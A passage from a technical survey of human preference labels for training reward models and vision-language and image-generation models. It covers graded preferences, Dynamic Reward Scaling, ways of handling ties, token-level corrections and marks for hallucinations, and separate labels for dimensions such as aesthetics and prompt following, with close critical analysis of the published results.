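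The two kinds of label also worked well in sequence. Training on ratings and then on graded preferences gave the best result in the table, 93.7, while the reverse order gave 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the scores. A rating model predicts values close to the 0 to 4 range that annotators used, but a Bradley-Terry model's scores can take any value. Their best model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, so a model that starts from such scores has large errors to correct before it can predict ratings. A fixed scale also lets developers discard all outputs below a certain quality, which they cannot do reliably with a model trained only on comparisons.

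### Who decides what "much better" means

A grade can serve as a measurement only if annotators agree on what it means. In the unfiltered HelpSteer2-Preference labels, agreement on the six grades (−3 to 3, without a zero) was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) used the same grades for a larger text dataset of 40,476 samples. Annotators from one company graded answers to general, science and programming questions, and their grades clustered around "better" in both directions. Annotators from another company graded answers in languages other than English, and their grades clustered around zero, with many slight preferences. The researchers suspect the first company trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences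 between the answers.

The weighted loss, which Wang and colleagues used again without repeating the comparison, counts a pair graded "better" twice as much as one graded "slightly better". If two companies' annotators grade the same differences more or less cautiously, the loss would therefore change how much each part of the dataset contributes. A reward model trained only on the multilingual data, which has more cautious grades, scored 82.4 on the benchmark RM-Bench, against 79.9 for one trained on the three English parts. On a second benchmark, JudgeBench, it scored 69.4 against 73.7. The languages and tasks differ too, so these results can't isolate the effect of the grades.

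Graded comparisons are also used to train multimodal models. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how annotators compared several answers to a question about an image or video on a five-level scale. The developers sampled the answers from their own best models and filtered them for variety in wording, meaning and length, because comparing near-copies reveals little. An existing reward model ranked the answers first, and the annotators started from its ranking. ByteDance Seed reports that this saved time and made the judgements more consistent. Some of this consistency may come from annotators accepting the same suggested ranking, in which case the grades contain some of the old reward model's errors.

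The developers also built rankings without annotators by using questions with known answers. Correct answers in the required format ranked highest, followed by wrong answers in that format, then wrong answers that ignored the format. They then trained a reward model that reads two answers and gives the probability that one is better, which they found more robust than Bradley-Terry scores. To cancel any preference for the answer shown first, they computed the probability with the answers in both orders. The probability from such a model indicates how clear a preference is, even if the training labels recorded only which answer was preferred.

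### Dynamic Reward Scaling

MM-RLHF's annotators ranked the answers, but Zhang and colleagues took the strength of each preference from a reward model that they had trained on the same dataset. Their method, Dynamic Reward Scaling, changes β in the DPO loss for each pair:

β(d) = β₀ · (1 + w · (1 − e^(−kd)))

Here d is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. β₀ is the starting value, w sets the largest possible increase and k determines how quickly β approaches it. With the values that Zhang and colleagues recommend, β₀ = 0.1, w = 0.5 and k = 0.5, a gap of 0.5 gives a β of 0.111 and a gap of 4 gives 0.143. β stays below 0.15 however large the gap is.

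If the reward model scores the answer that annotators rejected above the one they preferred, d is negative and the formula gives a value below 0.1. Zhang and colleagues restrict β to the range from β₀ to (1 + w)β₀, so such a pair trains with a β of 0.1, just like a pair with equal scores. The method keeps every human label unchanged and only gives more weight to pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer clearly higher.

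A higher β strengthens a pair's update only at first, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a stronger update. The slope of the DPO loss is β times one minus the predicted preference, so when training starts, a pair with a β of 0.143 affects the policy 29% more than one with 0.111. But β also determines how far the policy has to move. A predicted preference of 73% requires a log-ratio difference g_w − g_l of 9.0 at the lower β and only 7.0 at the higher one. Once the difference exceeds about 10, the pair with the higher β has the weaker effect. Multiplying the loss by 1.29 would strengthen the effect by 29% throughout and leave the required distance unchanged. Dynamic Reward Scaling therefore makes the policy learn clear preferences faster, but also holds it closer to the reference model on those pairs.

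Zhang and colleagues compare versions of the method in the paper's appendix, using a fifth of the data to train LLaVA-OV-7B, a 7-billion-parameter understanding model. Plain DPO on MM-RLHF already improved the model, most clearly at reading text in images and at conversation. Adjusting β according to the policy's own probabilities, a technique from language models, did not work. They suggest that the hand-ranked data contained too little noise for the adjustment to help, or that the policy's probabilities are a poor guide to quality in multimodal tasks. Using the gap from the separate reward model instead gave a steady improvement. Most combinations of w and k helped, as long as they were not both very large or both very small.

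The reward model orders 85% of the 170 test pairs correctly, compared with 74% for GPT-4o, so its scores are probably a usable measure of how strongly one output is preferred on this kind of data. But Dynamic Reward Scaling also raises the average β, which may account for some of the improvement. A run with β fixed at about 0.13 for every pair would separate the effect of a higher average from the effect of varying β between pairs.

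### What to do with ties

Annotators who compare good models often see two outputs of about the same quality. MM-RLHF's annotators could declare a tie, but the DPO loss needs a chosen and a rejected answer, so Zhang and colleagues had them create the missing answer. If all the answers were poor, ranking them would at most have shown which was the least bad, so the annotator wrote a correct one to serve as the chosen output. In one multiple-choice question, the options conflicted with the question itself, but the models picked an option anyway. The annotators rejected every answer and supplied a better one.

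If all the answers were good, the annotator made a faulty copy, either by giving a wrong option or by inserting errors into a longer text. The label on the resulting pair is certain, but a reward model may learn to recognise edited text instead of the error, which ByteDance Seed cites as a reason to avoid inserting errors. An obvious error probably also produces a large score gap, and Dynamic Reward Scaling would then give these artificial pairs more emphasis than many real comparisons. The new pair also doesn't record that the two good answers were judged equal.

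For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues did not allow ties, because they wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. Annotators could avoid choosing only by declaring both answers invalid. Ties reappeared when the researchers combined the votes. They kept the three most similar votes for each pair, removed pairs where these differed by more than two points, and rounded the average to a whole number. The result was zero in 22% of the samples, which they also excluded from training. Because the scale has no zero, votes within two points of each other can have an average that rounds to zero only if they are all slight preferences and disagree about the direction. The retained votes for every remaining pair therefore favour the same answer. Since disagreement about direction can no longer show how close a pair was, the strength grades become more useful.

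Dropping ties is simple but discards information. The weighted loss would discard it too, since a tie's grade of zero multiplies its loss by zero. Suppose annotators repeatedly judge a blue pixel-art spaceship and a green one equally good. A reward model would learn from those ties that colour doesn't matter. Without them, it may learn to prefer blue from a few pairs in which the blue ship happened to win, with nothing in the remaining data to correct it.

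One way to train on a tie is to count it as half a win for each output:

tie loss = −½ · log σ(r_A − r_B) − ½ · log σ(r_B − r_A)

This is lowest when the scores are equal. At a gap of 3 it is 1.55, compared with 0.69 at zero, so it draws the two scores together. The statistician Roger Davidson proposed a fuller model in 1970, which adds the tie as a third possible result. With D for the sum e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + ν · e^((r_A + r_B)/2), it gives

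P(A wins) = e^(r_A) / D and P(tie) = ν · e^((r_A + r_B)/2) / D

Training can estimate ν, which measures how readily people call a tie. At ν = 1, two outputs with equal scores tie a third of the time, and two outputs with a gap of 4 tie 12% of the time. The model needs data from annotators who were free to choose a tie, as Pick-a-Pic users were. It cannot recover ties from a dataset whose annotators had to pick a side, because reluctant and confident choices then have the same label unless the annotators also graded the strength of their preference.

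## Corrections and marks on the faulty part of an output

Rankings and grades apply to whole outputs, so they don't identify which part of an output earned the judgement. Suppose two descriptions of a photograph make ten statements each. Description A gets two wrong and description B gets three wrong, so an annotator rightly prefers A. Training on this label tends to make every statement in A more likely and every statement in B less likely. Although the label is correct, this is the wrong change for nine of the twenty statements, namely A's two false ones and B's seven true ones.

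Over many pairs some of this cancels out, because false statements appear more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones. In the example the ratio is only three to two, and a model needs many pairs to learn from such a weak tendency. Local labels address this difficulty, known as the credit assignment problem, directly by marking or repairing the faulty part of an output.

### What a correction removes

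Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, divide the difference between a preferred answer and an inferior one into three parts:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n

Y_p is the true preference, such as for an accurate answer over an inaccurate one. Y_s is shallow bias, meaning features that happen to accompany the chosen answers but aren't why people chose them, such as frequent use of a certain word. Y_n is variation in wording, since two answers can state the same fact differently. A model that learns Y_s may end up reward hacking. Y_n doesn't bias the model, but it obscures the preference, so more labels are needed.

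Nobody measures the three parts separately, but the equation shows what changes when an annotator edits an answer instead of choosing between two. Suppose a model describes an image as "Two brown horses stand beside a red fence while a farmer fills their trough," and the farmer is invented. The annotator deletes the farmer, the edited sentence becomes the chosen answer, and the original becomes the rejected one. The two answers differ only in the clause about the farmer, so there is almost no other variation in wording and little room for shallow bias.

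Editing also spares annotators the difficult decision of which mistake is worse. If one answer invents a farmer and the other gets the colour of the fence wrong, they can correct both. A person has also checked and repaired the chosen answer, whereas choosing between two flawed answers leaves errors in the preferred one.

To build their dataset, Yu and colleagues collected 1,400 prompts and had annotators correct the answers of Muffin, the understanding model they wanted to improve. The corrected answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages, which gives about 3,700 corrected passages across the 1,400 pairs. About 41% of the corrections concern objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

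### Giving the corrected words more weight

DPO normally adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens in an answer, so a corrected token counts as much as any other. Yu and colleagues replace this sum with a weighted average:

log-probability of an answer = (1/N) · (sum over unchanged tokens + γ · sum over corrected tokens)

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and γ was 5 in the experiments. If annotators corrected 4 tokens in a 64-token answer, those tokens make up 4/64 of the total weight (about 6%) when all tokens count equally, and 20/80 (25%) when γ is 5.

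The difference in practice is smaller than these percentages suggest, because DPO depends only on how the two answers differ. The text before the first correction is identical in both, so its probabilities cancel in the plain loss. Unchanged words after a correction follow different text, so their probabilities can differ somewhat. Plain DPO on corrected pairs therefore already concentrates on the corrections and what follows them.

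Dividing by N also shrinks the log-ratio difference, which has the same effect as using a far smaller β. Suppose training has moved the four corrected tokens apart by a total log-ratio difference of 4 and left the rest unchanged. With β at 0.5, the value Yu and colleagues used, plain DPO predicts an 88% preference. In the weighted version, the difference shrinks to 5 × 4/80, or 0.25, and the predicted preference is only 53%, so the pair continues to affect the model for much longer. If the plain version in their comparison used the ordinary sum and the same β, the two runs differed in this way as well as in the emphasis on corrected words.

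### Testing the efficiency claim

RLHF-V is best known for showing that a small number of corrections can replace many rankings. Yu and colleagues trained a model on 200 of their corrected answers, and its hallucination rate was about the same as when they trained it on 2,200 human rankings about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF.

The reported 34.8% reduction in hallucination with the full dataset covers objects only. On the paper's own test of 146 questions, in which people marked the false passages, the share of answers with an invented or misidentified object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%. Part of that reduction came from an earlier training step on VQAv2, an ordinary dataset of short questions and answers about images.

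| Training of Muffin | Any hallucination | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the steps below | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% |
| VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| VQAv2, then corrections with plain DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| VQAv2, then corrections with weighted DPO | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% |

Question answering alone accounts for half of the overall reduction. It did not reduce the number of answers with a false object, so the drop in that number from 50 to 32 is due to the corrections.

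There is little evidence that the weighting matters. The difference between 57.5% and 55.5% is three answers out of 146, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points. Weighted DPO did better on positions, plain DPO did better on numbers, and they tied on objects. Weighted DPO also did slightly better on MMHal-Bench, another test in the paper, but that test's 96 questions are among the same 146.

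In an automatic test on 300 images, the whole procedure produced a much larger improvement, reducing the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 50.5% to 12.2%. Yu and colleagues did not repeat this test for the separate training steps, so we can't tell from it how much the corrections contributed.

Comparing 200 corrections with 2,200 rankings understates the annotation behind the corrections. At the average rate, 200 corrected answers contain about 530 corrected passages, so the ratio of judgements is about one to four rather than one to eleven. Correcting an answer also takes more work than choosing one, but the paper gives no annotation times.

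The compared answers also came from different models. The corrections addressed Muffin's mistakes, while LLaVA-RLHF's annotators ranked answers from LLaVA. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on their corrections instead, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. The corrections may therefore have worked so well on Muffin partly because they were made to its own answers.

A later paper, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), supports this explanation. It concludes that DPO depends heavily on on-policy data, meaning answers that the model being trained would produce. An expert's correction is usually off-policy because it contains words the model did not choose. The paper's method therefore trains the model so that both the original and the revised answers become on-policy before applying DPO. It used 4,800 examples, while competing methods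 generally used over 10,000, and achieved the best results on more than half of the hallucination benchmarks tested.

### Fewer errors, less detail

Amirloo and colleagues independently compared three datasets by training LLaVA 1.6-7B, a newer model than Muffin, with plain DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The datasets were an expanded version of RLHF-V, the GPT-4V rankings of VLFeedback, and POVID, in which GPT-4V inserted errors into reference answers to create the rejected ones. The table shows AI judges' scores for avoiding hallucination and for helpfulness, and the share of known objects that the model mentioned when describing an image.

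| Training data | Avoiding hallucination | Helpfulness | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| VLFeedback (rankings) | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
| POVID (inserted errors) | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |
| RLHF-V (corrections) | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% |

The corrections were the most effective against hallucination, which supports RLHF-V's main claim with a test from outside that paper. But they made the model less helpful, and its descriptions mentioned fewer objects. Amirloo and colleagues point out that a model can hallucinate less simply by giving shorter, less useful answers. Corrections may encourage this, since the easiest way to repair a false statement is often to delete it, which makes the chosen answer shorter. The answers in RLHF-V also came largely from older models, which may have described less even before correction.

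Yu and colleagues found the opposite problem when they fine-tuned their model on 1,200 detailed image descriptions by GPT-4V to make it write more. It mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before, but its hallucination rate went back up from 55.5% to 75.3%. They conclude that training a model to describe details it cannot recognize teaches it to make them up. Corrections of a model's own answers are less likely to cause this, because they roughly keep the original level of detail.

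### Marking false clauses without rewriting them

Annotators can also mark faulty passages without correcting them. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) used this method for M-HalDetect, a dataset presented in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. They had InstructBLIP, an image-understanding model, write four descriptions of each of 4,000 photographs. Ten trained annotators divided these 16,000 descriptions into accurate passages, inaccurate passages and analysis, which covers subjective remarks such as a comment on a scene's mood. The annotators could also label a passage "unsure".

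These labels contain no preference pairs, so Gunjal and colleagues adapted the DPO loss to single passages. Write g for the logarithm of a passage's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, given all the text before it. The losses are

accurate passage: loss = −log σ(β · g)

inaccurate passage: loss = −log σ(−β · g)

With β at 0.5, doubling the probability of an accurate passage lowers its loss from 0.69 to 0.53, and halving the probability of an inaccurate one does the same. Training therefore raises the probability of true statements and lowers that of false ones, whether the answer as a whole is good or poor. In the example at the start of this section, the probabilities of all nine misdirected statements would move in the right direction.

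To test the trained model, people marked the descriptions it wrote for 50 new images. The truthful share of the descriptive text rose from 71% to 83%. Gunjal and colleagues noticed signs that the descriptions had also become slightly more generic and less precise.

The 83% truthful share came from ignoring analysis passages in training. When the researchers penalised them along with the inaccurate passages, the share was 70%, no better than before training. They suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a general remark. Making that remark less likely also makes the ending less likely, so the model continues writing after it has no more accurate details to add.

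Yu and colleagues object that marking a passage as false doesn't show the model what to write instead. A model that learns only to avoid "a farmer fills their trough" may replace the farmer with a child. A correction provides an accurate alternative. However, annotators who only mark false passages don't have to rewrite them, and their labels can also train a reward model to detect such passages.

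Gunjal and colleagues trained such reward models both on whole sentences and on the marked passages. The sentence model distinguished accurate from inaccurate text in 79.2% of cases and the passage model in 83.9%. This comparison favours the passage model because it received the exact boundaries of each passage from the annotators. Those boundaries would not be available for new answers, so they used a sentence model to choose among them. Picking the best of 64 descriptions raised InstructBLIP's truthful share to 87%, slightly more than direct training achieved, but required generating 64 times as much text.

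Their sentence model also needed the separate label for analysis. A version trained only to separate accurate from inaccurate text gave very high scores to subjective remarks, probably because they are easy to recognise as free of false details. Choosing answers by its scores would have favoured vague commentary over description.

### Marked regions in generated images

A fault in a generated image has a location in the picture and often also in the prompt. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected both for RichHF-18K, a dataset of 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, most of them photorealistic. Annotators marked one kind of point where something looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and another where the image did not match the prompt. They then clicked on the prompt words that the image had misrepresented or left out, such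 as "yellow" if the prompt asked for a yellow cat and the cat was black. They also gave each image four overall scores.

Each point stands for a disk with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height, which covers about 0.8% of a square image. Three people annotated each image. Liang and colleagues averaged the three annotators' marks into a heatmap, where a region has a high value if all three marked it, and used a majority vote to decide which words were misrepresented.

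Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict these labels for new images. Its heatmaps for implausible regions had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ones, but for mismatches with the prompt the correlation was only 0.21. They suggest that annotators may not agree on where a mismatch is. If a prompt asks for a spaceship with a flag and the picture has no flag, there is no obvious region to mark. Word labels avoid this problem, since an annotator can always click on "flag". But the model found only 34% of the misrepresented words, and 39% of the words it flagged were false positives.

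The experiments in that paper provide little evidence that local marks improve a generator. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Muse, an image generator, on its own images that had high predicted plausibility scores. In a blind comparison over 100 new prompts, people preferred the fine-tuned model's image in 52% of cases and the original's in 17%, and rated the rest about equal. The fine-tuning used the overall scores, not the heatmaps. Liang and colleagues also used heatmaps to select faulty regions for Muse to repaint, but they show the results only as examples.

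In *ImageDoctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the value of marks more directly by training a reward model on RichHF-18K and using it to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, another image generator, with reinforcement learning. The standard method compares each image's score with the average for a group of images from the same prompt, and gives every pixel in an image the same credit. Their version adds a local reward from the predicted heatmaps to the overall score, and compares each pixel's total with the group's average at the same position. Training can then reinforce a good image with a deformed hand everywhere except at the hand.

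The results are scores from ImageReward, a model trained on human rankings, which Guo and colleagues used as a judge:

| Reward used in training | ImageReward score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.818 |
| PickScore, a reward model with one overall score | 1.002 |
| ImageDoctor, overall scores only | 1.029 |
| ImageDoctor, overall scores and heatmaps | 1.100 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the heatmaps, because both use the same reward model. The version with heatmaps also scored highest with two other automatic judges, but no people compared the images. The 10% improvement that the paper claims over single-score rewards matches the difference from PickScore. Such percentages mean little, because scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero.

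Guo and colleagues only slightly improved the heatmaps' correlation with human marks, from 0.56 to 0.57 for implausible regions and from 0.21 to 0.23 for mismatches with the prompt. The correlation for the overall score of how well an image matches its prompt rose much more, from 0.47 to 0.81. A model can therefore become much better at detecting that an image doesn't match its prompt without learning to locate the mismatch as people do. This would fit the suspicion that the location labels are noisy.

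A correction can also be based on a local mark. *RPO* (2025) gives an AI model the image, a heatmap and any available list of mismatches, and asks it for two or three short editing instructions, such as changing a red dog to yellow. The original image and the edited one would form the same kind of pair as a description and its corrected version.

### Local labels made by models

Careful local annotation by people remains expensive, and much of the later work uses models instead. In *Hal-Eval* (2024), GPT-4 produced image descriptions with labelled hallucinations of four types. In a random check, about 30% of the annotated data still failed the paper's criteria. Such errors could harm training more under a weighted loss, because a passage wrongly marked as corrected would also count five times as much as the rest.

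Larger datasets with finer labels have followed. *HalLoc* (2025) has 155,000 samples, with individual tokens labelled for false objects, attributes, relationships and scenes. It is meant for training detectors that flag doubtful words with a confidence level, so that developers can decide how strict to be.

Developers can also create pairs that differ only in places by adding errors to a good answer. Amirloo and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from VLFeedback and replaced the rejected answers with copies of chosen answers that GPT-4 had edited to include errors. The score for avoiding hallucination rose from 3.00 to 3.33, almost as high as with the human corrections in RLHF-V, and helpfulness rose from 83.1 to 86.7. But the score on MMVet, a test of knowledge and visual reasoning, fell from 43.2 to 38.0.

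Amirloo and colleagues' work on reward models shows that editing answers can introduce a shallow bias of its own. A reward model trained on RLHF-V ordered 86% of held-out RLHF-V pairs correctly but only 12% of POVID pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The edited answer is always the better one in RLHF-V and always the worse one in POVID, so they suspect that the model learned to tell edited answers from original ones. Similarly, a model trained on POVID ordered only 24% of RLHF-V pairs correctly. Training on both datasets gave more balanced results, but accuracy on VLFeedback's ranked pairs remained low.

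Work from 2026 has made the training signal even more local. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) trains a model to base its answers on the relevant visual evidence. According to the paper, a preference at that level is too coarse to guide the text reliably, so the method adds one loss term for the passage that contains the answer and another for every token.

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) edits the image as well as the answer. One part of the training computes the preference only over the tokens that describe the edited detail. A second part, in which the model sees several images together, uses the whole answer. The method also trains on each pair in both directions. If the original photograph shows a red fence and the edited one a blue fence, "red" is right for the first image and wrong for the second. Because each answer is chosen once and rejected once, the model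 can't reduce its loss by recognising which text was edited and has to use the image.

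## Separate labels for separate dimensions

A correction or a mark shows where an output went wrong, but many outputs have no single faulty passage or region. They are better in one respect and worse in another.

Suppose a prompt asks for three cups on a table. Image A shows three cups but looks dull, while image B is attractive but shows only two. If half the raters care more about accuracy and half care more about beauty, the overall labels split evenly. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when both images have the same score, so the reward model doesn't learn that A is more accurate or that B is more attractive.

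The same raters could instead say which image matches the prompt better and which one looks better. If 95% choose A for the match and 95% choose B for the looks, each result corresponds to a score gap of 2.9, the first favoring A and the second favoring B. The raters agree almost completely on each quality and disagree only about which matters more, but their overall labels can't show that.

Overall labels lose less information across a whole dataset than they do in this one pair. Other pairs may contain equally attractive images that differ only in the number of cups, and raters will then favour the image with the correct number. The reward model can learn from those pairs that accuracy matters. Overall labels are least informative when two qualities rarely vary independently, for instance because a generator makes its most attractive images when it ignores part of the prompt.

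Conflicts also affect a policy that learns directly from the labels. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, write the overall reward as a weighted sum of the rewards for each dimension:

r = w_1 · r_1 + w_2 · r_2 + …

If raters prefer image A overall even though it is duller than image B, DPO makes the whole image more likely, including its dullness. The overall label is correct, but it trains the generator to make duller images. This is the same credit assignment problem as before, except that the label doesn't separate the qualities of an image, rather than the passages of a text.

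### How annotators label dimensions

The simplest method is to repeat the comparison for each dimension. Annotators for HPDv3++ compared two images from the same prompt and chose which followed the text better and which had higher aesthetic quality. Aesthetic quality included plausible anatomy, physical common sense and the absence of visible AI artifacts, so a hand with six fingers counted as an aesthetic fault.

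*HPSv3++* describes HPDv3++ as the first dataset with separate labels for text following and aesthetics, but at least one earlier dataset has both. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced MHP, which has 918,315 human choices on four dimensions: aesthetics, match with the prompt, detail and overall quality. *HPSv3++* bases its claim on a comparison with ImageRewardDB, Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and HPDv3, which leaves out MHP. HPDv3++ may still be the first such dataset built on images from a recent, more capable generator.

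Annotators can also rate each output separately. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for image editing, where a model changes an existing picture according to an instruction. Trained annotators scored seven edits for each of 9,557 tasks. They rated each edit from 1 to 4 on instruction following, which includes leaving the rest of the picture alone, and on visual quality, giving about 134,000 scores in total. Seven edits make 21 pairs per task, or 200,697 pairs overall, which matches the reported size of more than 200,000 preference pairs. The annotators may therefore not have compared any two edits directly.

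*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the dimensions further, into a checklist. Annotators chose a level for each of 18 aspects of an image or 20 aspects of a video, such as clarity, lighting or the correctness of hands. The researchers then converted these levels into answers to 61 yes/no questions for images and 64 for videos. An image that an annotator called "clear", for example, gets a "no" for "Is the image very clear?" and a "yes" for "Is the image clear?" and every less demanding question about clarity. The reported 5 million answers about 81,000 images and videos thus come from roughly 1.5 million choices by annotators.

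The right dimensions can depend on the task. *OneReward* (Gong, Wang et al., 2025) covers edits to a marked area of a picture. A convincing new object there is a success if the user asked the model to fill the area, but a failure if the user asked it to remove something. Annotators therefore judged filled and extended pictures on structure, consistency with the surroundings, match with the prompt and aesthetics, but judged removals only on how cleanly the object had disappeared. They picked the best and worst of several candidates separately for each dimension, so one image could win on one dimension and lose on another. They skipped a dimension if the candidates hardly differed on it.

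MM-RLHF's annotators ranked the understanding models' answers and also scored each one for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics. The description of the horses that includes an invented farmer might score well for helpfulness, because it is more detailed, but badly for faithfulness.

| Dataset | What annotators record | How the reward is formed |
|---|---|---|
| MHP | A choice for each of four dimensions | One network, told which dimension to score |
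| HPDv3++ | A choice for each of two dimensions | One score trained on both kinds of label |
| EditReward | Two scores from 1 to 4 for each edit | Average of two predicted scores |
| VisionReward | Levels for 18 or 20 aspects | Weighted sum of yes/no answers |
| OneReward | Best and worst candidate for each dimension | One judgement per dimension, averaged |

The table omits MM-RLHF because the training methods in its paper make little use of the separate scores. Dynamic Reward Scaling, for example, uses only one number for each answer. Zhang and colleagues also remark that current alignment methods underuse the scores for individual dimensions.

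### Whether training keeps the dimensions apart

Separate labels resolve the conflict between the two cup images only if the reward model can tell which dimension each label is about. HPSv3++, the reward model for HPDv3++, gives each image a single score, and its first training stage applies the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss to both kinds of label. With one label for A on text following and one for B on aesthetics, the total loss is

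−log σ(r_A − r_B) − log σ(r_B − r_A)

This is twice the loss given for a tie in the section on rankings, and it is lowest when both scores are equal. The separate labels thus have the same effect as overall labels that split evenly, and the score can't represent that each image wins on one dimension. Separate labels still help on other pairs, for example by giving a clear label for accuracy where one image is only slightly prettier.

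EditReward has a more elaborate loss. For each edit and each dimension, the model predicts a mean score μ and a variance, which represents the uncertainty of the score. Wu and colleagues tried three ways of merging the two means:

merged score = min(μ_1, μ_2), or (μ_1 + μ_2) / 2, or μ_1 + μ_2

The loss is −log P, where P is the predicted probability that the preferred edit wins. Because each edit's score is uncertain, P is an average over the scores the two edits might have. If the preferred edit's merged score is higher by 1 and both scores are certain, P is 73%. If each score has a variance of 1, P falls to about 68%. Uncertainty keeps P closer to 50%, so an ambiguous pair that the model ranks wrongly adds less to the loss.

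The merging rule determines how much a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. An edit scored 4 and 2 has the same average as one scored 3 and 3, but the minimum favours the second. With the average or the sum, the published loss doesn't tie either predicted score to a particular dimension. Raising μ_1 by 1 and lowering μ_2 by 1 for the same edit leaves the loss unchanged, so the model could fit the preferences perfectly without learning which score stands for instruction following.

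Wu and colleagues also use the separate ratings to train on ties. If two edits tie overall but each wins on one dimension, they include the pair twice with opposite labels. They expect this to teach the model about the trade-off between the dimensions, and they report smoother training. In the published formulas, however, the loss uses the merged scores, and neither copy identifies the dimension its label came from. The two copies therefore pull the merged scores together, as the conflicting labels in HPDv3++ do. This is a sensible way to treat a tie, but it doesn't teach the model which edit is better on each dimension.

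Naming the dimension in the reward model's input avoids this problem. OneReward's model sees two images together with a question that names the task and the dimension, such as whether the first image is better than the second for aesthetics. Training raises the probability of "yes" when the better image comes first and of "no" when it comes second:

loss = −½ · [log P(yes | better, worse, question) + log P(no | worse, better, question)]

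The two labels for the cups no longer conflict, because they rate different dimensions. The MHP reward model similarly keeps only the prompt words that relate to the chosen dimension and scores the image against them.

VisionReward separates the dimensions in a different way. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an AI model to answer the yes/no questions, then computed the reward as

R = w_1 · x_1 + w_2 · x_2 + … + w_N · x_N

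x_i is 1 if the answer to question i is "yes" and 0 otherwise. In an invented example with three questions, matching the prompt might have a weight of 1.2, beautiful colours 0.6 and a beautiful background 0.5. Image A scores 1.2 because its three cups match the prompt, and image B scores 1.1 for its colours and background. From the gap of 0.1, the model predicts that 52% of people prefer A. Unlike a single learned score, the sum shows why the two images score nearly the same.

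Xu and colleagues fitted the weights on the checklist answers to ordinary overall preferences. They used logistic regression, which here amounts to a Bradley-Terry model whose score is the weighted sum. Because there are only about 60 weights, a few overall labels are enough, and most of the annotation effort goes into the checklist. Accuracy on the test set of HPDv2, an earlier dataset of image preferences, was 77.6% with 200 pairs and 81.3% with 4,000, and it didn't rise further with 8,000.

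### Do separate labels improve the reward model?

To isolate the value of separate labels, a researcher would train two reward models on the same pairs, one with an overall label and one with a label for each dimension, and test both on the same human choices. No experiment with these datasets follows this design exactly.

HPSv3++ orders 79.1% of the aesthetic test pairs and 88.1% of the text-following test pairs correctly. With more than 4,000 pairs in each test set, the difference is much too large to be chance. The training stages make it hard to credit the separate labels, however:

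| Reward model | Aesthetics | Text following |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, original | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 on a newer base model | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After stage 1, with labels for both dimensions | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After stage 2, the full HPSv3++ | 79.1% | 88.1% |

Stage 1 improved accuracy on both text following and aesthetics over the newer base model, but only text following ended up clearly above the original HPSv3. Stage 2 used labelled data for aesthetics and unlabelled images from several generators. Accuracy on text following rose by 8.3 points in this stage, almost twice the gain on aesthetics, even though it had no new labels for text following. *HPSv3++* doesn't include a run with overall labels for the same images.

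The closest comparison for EditReward concerns the model's last layers. One version used a shared output layer for both dimensions, and others had a separate one for each:

| Output layers and merging rule | GenAI-Bench | AURORA-Bench | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, average | 60.2 | 56.8 | 36.8 |
| Separate, average | 64.0 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Separate, sum | 59.6 | 55.2 | 37.6 |
| Separate, minimum | 60.0 | 57.3 | 36.6 |

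Wu and colleagues conclude that separate layers capture the two dimensions better. The separate layers lead by 3.8 points on GenAI-Bench, whose editing part has about 900 pairs, but make no difference on EditReward-Bench. The sum is twice the average, so those two versions rank any set of predicted scores identically, yet their GenAI-Bench results differ by 4.3 points. If a change of scale matters that much, the separate layers' smaller lead may reflect details of training. All four versions also learned from the same two-dimensional ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how well an overall label would have worked.

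Xu and colleagues found that VisionReward's accuracy rose with the number of checklist questions. This suggests that the extra questions carry useful information, but it doesn't compare a checklist with a single overall label. Comparisons with other reward models are mixed. On HPDv2, VisionReward reached 81.7%, slightly below the 83.3% of HPSv2, which gives a single score. On pairs of six-second videos, VisionReward reached 72.1% and the next best model, HPSv2, reached 62.5%. However, HPSv2 scores individual images, while VisionReward was trained on videos. VideoScore, which was also trained on videos and uses five dimensions, scored only 54.9%, so having several dimensions wasn't enough by itself.

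Gong and colleagues compared their trained image editor with the model they started from and with commercial products, but not with an editor trained on overall preferences.

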